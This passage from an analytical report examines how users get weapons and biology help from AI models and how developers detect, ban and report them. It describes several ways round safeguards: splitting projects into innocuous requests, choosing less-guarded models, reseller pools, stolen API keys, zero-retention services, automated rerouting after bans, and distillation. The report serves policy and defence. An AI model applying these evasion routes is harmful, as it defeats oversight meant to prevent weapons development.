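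The gap was also serious because many of the outside vendors that recruited the contractors had no screening that could have stopped even an unsophisticated threat actor. Anthropic allows some people to use its models without the classifiers, but those with this access in February had all gone through some form of vetting. They included up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company, a few hundred others, and American officials with security clearances. Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. thezvi concludes that a person who claims to have beaten the classifiers may only have found a route where they weren't running.

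### Work that looks harmless piece by piece

Splitting a project into separate requests is probably the simplest way to defeat a classifier, and users did it in all four weapons development cases that Anthropic disclosed. Code that estimates an aircraft's position, a script that runs a flight simulation and a question about a small computer would each look like ordinary engineering, even to a reviewer who read every word. In the fake dating network that Anthropic also disclosed, the instructions to Claude looked like those of a normal companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

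Developers can more easily separate real cases from false alarms by judging whole accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the 100 million conversations in the example come from 10 million accounts with ten conversations each. If false alarms fell at random, only one or two of those accounts would get three or more in a day. Someone developing weapons who held all ten suspicious conversations on one account would stand out.

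In practice, false alarms aren't random. Some users, such as a virology student or a novelist writing about a bombing, would set off classifiers again and again. The calculation also assumes that the classifier recognises each piece as weapons work, which splitting the project prevents. The Moscow procurement manager could have sent a thousand requests for price quotes without triggering the classifier.

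### Research the classifier was never meant to stop

Both toxin projects fell outside the intended scope of Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic cites captopril, a common blood pressure drug, to show why such research is hard to classify. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse, and at that stage their work would have been hard to distinguish from weapons research.

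Anthropic blocks such research altogether on Fable 5, which it admits makes the model unusable for professional biology and drug development. Blocked requests go to Opus 5, the model that wrote the complete orthopoxvirus application. A weapons scientist therefore can't use Anthropic's best model for this work, but may still get adequate help with a grant proposal from its second-best.

### Older and less guarded models

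Anthropic reserves the classifiers that block answers in real time for its more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), only the Claude Opus 4 family had them in September 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic listed four models with classifiers, but Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and several older models still had only baseline protection, which consists of the usage policy, refusal training and channels for reporting problems.

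Anthropic counts it as a partial success that the avian influenza researcher had to use these models. That is reasonable if its tests measured the right abilities, but the tests that decide a model's level of protection are about chemistry and biology. A model that is poor at planning virus experiments can still be good at writing drone software, and a biology test would not show it.

Users seem to compare safeguards when choosing a model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's skill at cyberattacks but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, and said explicitly that they chose these models for their weaker safeguards. A weapons team could quickly make the same comparison.

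### Resellers and stolen accounts

When people use a model through a reseller, an account no longer corresponds to one person. One account may carry the requests of a dozen strangers, as in the orthopoxvirus case, so a pattern that would stand out in one scientist's account gets lost among other people's homework and code. One customer's requests may also be spread over many accounts. Both make it much harder for developers to connect one person's suspicious conversations.

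Alibaba reached Claude through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it.

Other users steal access from legitimate customers. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the password that lets its software send requests to a model, and used it for about three weeks. Requests sent with a stolen key seem to come from a respectable business in a supported country, so neither the regional block nor a check on new accounts would stop them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked keys, especially those of organisations exempt from its classifiers.

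Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. This makes sense against a company like Alibaba, which leaves a lot of evidence, but is less promising against a single researcher who buys a few hours of access from a reseller.

### Conversations that nobody keeps

Zero data retention is useful because a hospital or a law firm may not be able to use a model if the developer keeps copies of its files. Automatic checks can still run while the model is answering, because they don't need to store anything. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving models works for these customers too, although the company can't always explain afterwards why it stopped a conversation.

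The developer loses the ability to review past requests. If a classifier misses something, no later search will find it, and if an investigator becomes suspicious of an account, its earlier requests are gone. In the chikungunya case, the scientists' questions went through a service that kept nothing. Anthropic probably learned as much as it did because the people who ran the platform also used Claude for their own programming, through other accounts whose content Anthropic did keep, a mistake that a more careful operator would have avoided.

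### Users who come back, and users who leave

The same platform is the best example of a failed ban. Its operator returned within days, and the scientists kept accessing Claude through partner services.

A ban closes an account, but the operator keeps the software, the customers and the money to open another. New accounts are cheap, and the people who run such a platform do so for a living. The ban still delayed the operator and removed part of its network, and Anthropic learned from the activity it observed after the operator returned that the chikungunya project had gone beyond a grant application. When a developer can't keep someone out permanently, watching what they do next may be the most valuable part of enforcement, but the person gets more help in the meantime.

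Banned users can also switch to other models. Many already have accounts with other companies, and open-weight models need no account. The virologists' platform had automated this switch. After the bans, its developer added a test to check that questions Claude would normally refuse did not reach Claude.

Because of such switching, a fall in the number of requests a developer blocks can mean that people have given up or that they have learned which questions to ask elsewhere. Anthropic discovered the platform because its classifier had blocked a request. Once the platform sent such requests to a competitor, Anthropic would see fewer dangerous questions from these scientists even if they were asking just as many.

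## How much difference did the AI's help make?

A dangerous answer that gets past the safeguards may still change very little. For it to matter, the model has to be good at the task, the user has to be able to act on the answer, and the project has to overcome every other obstacle to building a working weapon. Evidence about one of these conditions doesn't settle the others, though people often cite it as if it did. For example, a model can write a perfect laboratory plan for a student who then contaminates every sample.

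### Can a model write the software for an attack drone?

Anthropic tested this in September 2026 with simulated flights that involved steering a drone into a vehicle, dropping a load on a target, or navigating with unreliable satellite positioning. It reported results for four of its own models and for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

In the steering test, the drone started a few hundred metres from a vehicle and had 90 seconds to hit it, using software the model had written. Each model got a written brief and 12 launches, and after each launch it received the flight path and the drone's camera and sensor records to learn from. Anthropic repeated this five times in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches per model. It varied the starting conditions between launches so that code written for one scene would fail in the next.

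| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits on a car moving at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The parked car accounted for more than 40 percent of Opus 5's hits and nearly all of Kimi K3's. When the vehicle had dull colours, Opus 5 hit it on 8 percent of launches and the other models never did. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys, as a vehicle in a war zone is likely to be. The overall figure of 20 percent therefore depends heavily on which settings Anthropic chose to include.

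The scores also count the early launches that a model used to find its own mistakes, so a model that needed ten attempts to get its code right would score badly even if the final version worked well.

Dropping a load was easier. Even Kimi K3 came within five metres of a stationary target on 83 percent of flights, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost never missed. When the target moved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of flights and no other model reached 10 percent. In the navigation test, Opus 5 typically ended up 15 to 20 metres from its destination when the satellite signal dropped out, while Kimi K3 was more than 100 metres off. Every model failed when it received a false signal that drifted slowly.

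Opus 5 did best overall, although Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos models much more tightly. A developer that puts its strictest controls on its strongest general model could easily leave the model that is best at programming drones under weaker controls.

Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions or a human engineer to correct them. The claim is reasonable for the software, since an engineer working with Opus 5 should do better than Opus 5 alone. It is less convincing for a real drone, because the tests involved no hardware and the simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape. However, real drones often carry better cameras than the simulated one, which could make the task easier.

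These tests had no human participants, so they can't show how much the model would help a person. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure this uplift directly.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a working biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

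For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers can't explain the result.

Four people in the AI group completed the core set (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show whether the AI helped or hindered.

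But only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group. About 69 percent of its members learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate disadvantage to a substantial benefit, so the trial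 doesn't show that AI made no difference, but it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could quickly turn an amateur into a competent virologist.

Participants who had access to the models rated them less useful in week eight than in week two, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't.

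In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, one of the trial's authors said the result had surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The author also warned that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, which made their job easier than a real attempt would be. But a determined group would have more than the trial's eight weeks and could learn to use the models better. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

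### Was the problem clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges the common view that the trial proved laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The paper draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting lab work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But the notebooks showed that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

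If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognised a good plan may also have been better at the practical work. Still, bad advice seems to have been a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. These models also handle badly worded questions better. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so better advice would not have removed the practical difficulty.

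Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people treat very different skills as one obstacle. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, but diagnosing an experimental failure that nobody has documented can take years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, without a teacher or AI. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed the whole core set, and a real project would involve many more steps. A beginner who can perform each technique may still be unable to combine them.

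The trial is also a poor guide to Anthropic's biology cases because the users in those cases were trained scientists, who can ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that even basic university training in biology may let people gain more from a model than novices do. This would be difficult to test in a laboratory because, as METR points out, expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the research is new.

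### Newer models

METR notes that four new leading models came out while the novice trial was running, and the models available now are considerably better. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, and the newer evidence comes mostly from computer-based work.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested beat the median human expert on three tasks that combined biology with software. In a real laboratory, a robot running scripts written by one of the models assembled DNA correctly. A robot can therefore take over some of the practical work that the novices found hard, though the user would still need access to the robot and would have to know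 what to ask it to make.

Planning a complete experiment is harder than any single step. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could design whole DNA-cloning projects, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent. The failed plans usually looked complete and well argued, and only someone who already understood the experiment would notice the errors. A novice might spend weeks following a flawed plan that an expert could correct in an afternoon.

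Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model materially increased novices' capabilities. The trial is weak evidence for this because it had few participants, one of whom had very different results from the rest. It also involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, which should be more informative.

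Ordinary science shows a similar gap between computer work and laboratory work. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### What the companies' biology tests measure

AI developers rarely run laboratory trials before releasing a model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined the evaluations that eight companies used instead. Question-and-answer tests that a computer can mark made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already come close to full marks on most of the public tests of this kind.

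A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer questions about virology probably can't help much with a virus. A high score shows that the model knows a lot, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a lab. As models improved, the tests could therefore no longer rule out danger, and they still couldn't demonstrate it.

Ho and Berg also found that the companies described many of their own tests too vaguely for outsiders to judge. In one case Anthropic compared people who had Claude with people who had only the internet, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk. The internet group's baseline was 25 percent, so a fivefold improvement would be 125 percent, and Anthropic had not explained how the scale worked. Publishing the range of possible scores would be unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, though companies have good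 reason to keep some details about dangerous biology secret. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biology evaluations.

They criticized the tests but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards in May 2025, because the evidence could not rule out serious help to amateurs. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Accurate guidance is necessary for that, but the novice trial suggests it is far from sufficient.

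Newer tests are more realistic in some respects. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI said older tests rely on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, whereas real laboratory work involves many failed experiments and unclear images. The new tasks are a better test of whether a model could help someone who is stuck, but they still can't measure whether that person would manage to fix the problem.

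### From finished software to a working weapon

None of the disclosed cases shows that AI help led to a weapon that would not otherwise exist. The Yemeni group came closest, and its rocket test apparently failed. Bombs went off in Las Vegas and Palm Springs after the bombers consulted chatbots, but that doesn't show they needed the answers.

One failed launch shows little about how useful Claude was. Established rocket programmes lose test vehicles too, and a group that fails sooner can start preparing its next launch sooner. Without Claude, the group might have hired a programmer, got help from abroad or used another model, and these would have taken different amounts of time.

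The users in all four weapons-development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. They needed less help than a beginner would, so Claude probably accounts for less of whatever they achieved. But they were also well placed to use its help, because they could test the code, recognise mistakes and put the results into a real device.

How much time AI can save depends on what else the project needs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rocket programme takes 24 months, with 8 months of software development followed by 16 months of manufacturing and testing. If AI helps programmers write the software four times as fast, the software takes 2 months and the whole programme takes 18. Even if the software took no time, the programme would still take 16 months. A group with no programmer would gain much more, because it might never finish the software without the model.

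Biology has similar limits. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift. This suggests that they saw obstacles besides laboratory skill. Doubling the likelihood would still be very serious, but these are judgements about a hypothetical result.

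Materials and testing probably limit a long-range missile programme much more than a project to modify a small commercial drone. Someone who buys the drone ready-made mostly needs software and an explosive. AI's help with software could therefore matter most for relatively cheap weapons, which are also the ones small armed groups are most likely to use.

### Open-weight models and copied abilities

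People can run an open-weight model without an account, so its developer can't ban them. Skilled users can also retrain the model to refuse less. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, the developer can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, and many people use them through a hosting service that could monitor requests and close accounts. A state laboratory or a well-funded armed group could avoid relying on such a service by buying its own computers.

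Anthropic's tests suggest that how much such users would lose by giving up the best closed models depends on the task. Opus 5 hit vehicles about 12 times as often as Kimi K3, but the gap was much smaller in some of the company's tests of finding people. When models estimated where social media users lived from a week of their posts, Kimi K3's typical error was about 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for the best Claude model. Anthropic says the gap in weapons software "should not be mistaken for safety". The company sells closed models and has an interest in saying so, but it is right that a weaker model can be good enough for a simple task. A user who already has working code from Claude may only need a model that can maintain it.

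Open-weight models can also catch up with closed ones through distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the weaker model picking up general reasoning ability, which improves performance on almost every task.

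Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Most can't, because classifiers, identity checks and bans are separate from the model's answers and stay with Anthropic. Refusals are part of the answers, but a company that wants a capable model has reason to leave them out of its training data. Anthropic's earlier post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, said a little more cautiously that copied models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards. It warned that the risk multiplies if the developer releases the copy for anyone to download.

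A company that copies Claude could add its own safeguards, so distillation doesn't necessarily produce an unprotected model. But Alibaba's copying campaign concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks, which classifiers that block questions about weapons aren't designed to stop. The rocket and drone teams also wanted Claude's skill at software engineering. Anthropic caught Moonshot training on Claude's answers too, though it is unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability to write drone software came from them.

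## When do developers tell the authorities or one another?

When a developer bans someone for asking how to make a poison, that person loses access only to that company's models. The developer decides, mostly on its own, whether to tell the police or warn other companies whose models the person might try next.

Developers often act against a user without telling anyone else. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 post on community safety that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. But a developer can warn other developers, report the user to the police or an intelligence service, or publish the case. The choice matters because another developer can look for the same people on its own service, while the police can find out whether someone who asked about a toxin has bought the equipment to make it.

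### OpenAI's test for calling the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user doesn't need to have mentioned a target, a method and a date for OpenAI to do this. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them alongside the user's other activity. The staff pass a small share of cases on for a longer investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

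OpenAI added that flexibility after deciding not to alert police about a user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its systems flagged the user in June 2025, after several days of conversations describing gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided against it, applying what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold", The Next Web (2026) reported.

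After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time, but that it would refer the account under its revised criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban, and that OpenAI discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

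The word "imminent" suits a planned shooting better than a weapons programme. Someone with a gun can act the same day, but a rocket or a pathogen takes months or years of work, and for most of that time nobody is in immediate danger. The Yemeni group might have met the test just before its launch, but the avian influenza researcher, whose project was at a very early stage, almost certainly would not have. OpenAI may refer such cases anyway, but its published test doesn't commit it to doing so.

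### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff and the company's legal team disagreed over how often to call the police. Staff wanted to refer more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to a summary of the article, Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Another summary, Ben's Bites' *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, mentions that ChatGPT had given advice on weapons and role-played mass shootings.

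OpenAI then announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times the Journal's upper figure. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain so large a change. The looser criteria are probably a major cause, along with the pressure on OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge.

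The new figure, from a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, covers possible violence of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people were referred for seeking help with a weapon. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post doesn't break the referrals down by place or outcome. Rijo adds that it doesn't identify the agencies that received them or separate threats against particular people from broader plots.

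OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, so he must have been detained around 20 June. The referral therefore came before the quarter started, and OpenAI's best-documented example is not one of the 200.

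### Why nobody told the police about the poison requests

OpenAI banned the people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons but didn't notify the authorities about any of them. According to Pearl, OpenAI told the Journal that it passes such requests to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If that is its policy, either it found no such danger among hundreds of users or it didn't follow the policy.

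The first explanation is possible, since curiosity or fiction could account for many of the requests. But many of the requests date from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI also decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI has since conceded that it would have reported the attacker under its current criteria, but it has not said whether it would have reported any of the poison requests under them.

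The quality of ChatGPT's answers should also affect the decision to report a user, because accurate instructions make a user more dangerous, whatever their intentions, and a refusal teaches them little. The outside experts who called some of the answers "deadly accurate" also thought they could be usable in mass-casualty attacks, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI's published test covers the risk that the conversation reveals but doesn't mention the information ChatGPT provided.

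OpenAI is more willing to tell parents. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. When OpenAI bans an adult, it may not tell anyone else.

### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Its descriptions of individual cases in the September publication are only slightly more specific.

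| Case | Recipients, in Anthropic's words |
|---|---|
| Rocket and missiles, Yemen | "public- and private-sector partners" |
| Chikungunya research and the virologists' platform | "affected AI labs and government authorities" |
| Targeting of American naval forces, Iran | "government authorities" |
| Fake dating network, China | "industry partners, including other AI labs" |
| The five other conventional weapons cases | None named in the individual accounts |
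| The four other biology cases | None named in the individual accounts |

Anthropic may have shared information about a case even where it names no recipient. In its introduction to the four weapons development cases, it says that it informed other companies where it found the users on their platforms, and shared reports with other partners "as appropriate". But readers can't tell which of those cases this covers. A "public-sector partner" could be an intelligence agency or a civilian ministry, in the United States or elsewhere, and Anthropic doesn't report what any recipient did with the information.

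It makes sense that Anthropic mentions governments more than police forces. The Houthis control northern Yemen, so the local police would be unlikely to arrest a group for building missiles there. A Chinese researcher who writes targeting software for the army is probably not breaking Chinese law. In both cases a foreign intelligence service would have more use for the information. Export control officials might also use such information. If they had learned that the Moscow procurement manager wanted German-made sensors, they could have warned the manufacturer to check orders from Chinese distributors carefully. Anthropic doesn't say whether it told them.

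Anthropic doesn't set out a threshold comparable to OpenAI's. It writes that in a simpler world, where malicious users stated their intent, it would report them to the authorities. It adds that early knowledge of dual-use research gives governments a chance to respond through policy and, "in the most extreme cases", law enforcement. This suggests that Anthropic would treat an openly malicious user differently from a scientist with unclear motives. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic wide discretion over ambiguous cases, which include all five of its biology cases.

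### Warnings between developers

Users spread their work across several models, so developers need one another's information. They can share it by publishing reports, contacting one another directly or going through an industry body. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists two industry collaborations, the Forum and the Tech Coalition, which works against online child abuse. The public record doesn't show whether developers shared any of the disclosed weapons cases through the Forum. These six companies are all American, so a warning to them would not reach a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

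Weapons requests are also harder to share than some other kinds of abuse. Companies can turn a known abuse image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compare it with new uploads without sending the image to one another. Hashes don't work for requests such as help with rocket software, because users word them differently. Developers can share email addresses, payment details and network addresses, but these soon go out of date. The operator of the virologists' platform was using new identities within weeks of the bans. A description of the operator's methods would stay useful for longer but would also match more innocent users.

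Anthropic warned other companies about that platform, but the platform still sent biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had warned the companies behind those models, or whether they took any action.

Wider sharing can also harm users. If developers automatically enforced one another's bans, one company's mistake could lock a virologist out of every leading model. Warning other companies so they can investigate for themselves is much safer than keeping a common blacklist.

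### Does any law require a referral?

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to report someone who asks for help with a weapon, according to CybersecAsia. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to report the poison requests. A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, which is different from a general duty to report users.

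Under American law, communications providers may disclose the contents of messages to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. It is unclear how far that statute covers chatbots. The emergency exception, like OpenAI's own test, fits an imminent attack better than a long research project.

European law comes closer to imposing a duty to report. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen in the future. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is a hosting service, but OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it apparently accepts that the Act covers at least part of its business. If Article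 18 applies, a company would probably have to report a user in France who described a plan to poison someone, but probably not a grant application for research on a virus, since the application alone doesn't suggest a crime.

In Britain, anyone who knows or believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence if they withhold it from the police without a reasonable excuse. Parliament did not write the rule with AI in mind. If a developer's software flagged a conversation but nobody read it, the developer could reasonably argue that it didn't know what the conversation contained.

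### How banks report suspicious customers

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. Most large transfers are innocent, criminals disguise theirs as ordinary business, and the bank often sees only part of the scheme. American law still requires banks to report their suspicions. A separate rule requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find.

| | Suspicious transactions | Child sexual abuse material | Weapons requests to an AI model |
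|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Banks and some other financial businesses | Online services | Nobody, under federal law |
| To whom | FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Whomever the developer chooses |
| Threshold | Usually $5,000 or more, with "reason to suspect" a crime or evasion | Knowledge of apparent abuse | At OpenAI, "imminent and credible risk" |
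| Legal protection | Immunity from civil lawsuits over the report | Limited immunity | Emergency disclosures, if the law covers chatbots |

A bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it must telephone the authorities immediately in urgent cases. It must not tell the customer about the report. Banks that register with FinCEN can also share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism with one another, with protection from lawsuits. AI developers have no equivalent scheme designed for suspected weapons work.

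The banks' threshold for reporting is far lower than OpenAI's. Probably all eleven of Anthropic's weapons and biology cases would give an investigator "reason to suspect" something, because of the subject matter and the disguised locations. Only the Yemeni group and perhaps the Russian drone team, with its strike point in Ukraine, come close to posing an imminent risk of harm.

But banks have to verify their customers' identities, so their reports usually contain a real name. A report about the orthopoxvirus application might have contained only a random email address and the details of a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Money laundering is also a crime in itself, whereas asking how a toxin works usually isn't.

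The Constitution probably also protects chatbot conversations more than bank records. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in their bank's records. Courts have given the contents of emails more protection, and chatbot conversations seem more like emails. If Congress ordered developers to search those conversations, judges might treat the searches as the government's own and exclude evidence found without a warrant.

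The child abuse law largely avoids that problem by requiring services to report what they find but not to look for it. OpenAI sent more than 126,000 reports to the National Center in the first half of 2026, although several reports can concern the same user or image. The center reviews the reports and forwards them to law enforcement agencies. A weapons law with the same design would let a developer reduce its obligations by searching less or by offering zero data retention to more customers.

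### The case for a duty to report, and the case against

The best argument for a duty to report is that companies currently decide in private whether to report and have reasons not to. A referral can bring bad publicity and anger customers, and it may force the company to admit that its model gave a dangerous answer. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees who had reviewed the conversations wanted to call the police, but their managers overruled them. A legal threshold would at least make the rule public and the same for every developer.

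A single recipient could also combine reports from different developers. One company might see a user asking about a pathogen and another might see the same person looking for laboratory equipment, but neither might think what it saw was worth reporting to the police. FinCEN lets investigators connect reports from different banks in this way. Doing the same for weapons work would require developers to report at a much lower threshold than imminent harm.

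A low threshold for reporting would harm privacy much more. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent fantasies, often because they don't want to tell another person. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the anger when OpenAI mentioned, deep in a long post about mental health, that it might pass threats to the police. A person who fears a police visit may stop asking for help with violent thoughts, which could make an attack more likely.

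Innocent people would also come under suspicion. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece that favours more reporting, acknowledges this danger for people discussing fiction, journalism, mental health or political anger. Scientists may face greater risks. Anthropic kept its biologists' names from the public for their safety, but a government that received the names might also harm them.

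The Brazilian case shows how seriously a referral can affect a person. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators couldn't tell whether he was answering a question or continuing a story that the model had suggested. Any duty to report should require the developer to include the model's replies.

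The number of reports could also be a problem. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, a second filter left about 100 false alarms and 8 or 9 real cases a day. If that one developer sent all of them to the police, it would make almost 40,000 reports a year, around 50 times OpenAI's current rate. More than nine in ten would be about innocent people. American financial businesses already file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because the law punishes a failure to report much more heavily than an unnecessary report. Human review before each referral would reduce the number, as long as the law didn't penalise reviewers for reasonably dismissing a case.

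A duty could also push users towards open-weight models on their own computers, where no company could see their requests. This objection is strongest for organised groups. The virologists' platform already switched models automatically, and a state laboratory can run its own. The objection is weaker for individuals acting alone, many of whom take few precautions. Matthew Livelsberger, for example, put his questions about explosives to an ordinary commercial chatbot. Police can also do the most about people like him, because they have no government to protect them and often live in a country where OpenAI can make a referral.

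## Do weapons treaties, sanctions and export controls reach AI help?

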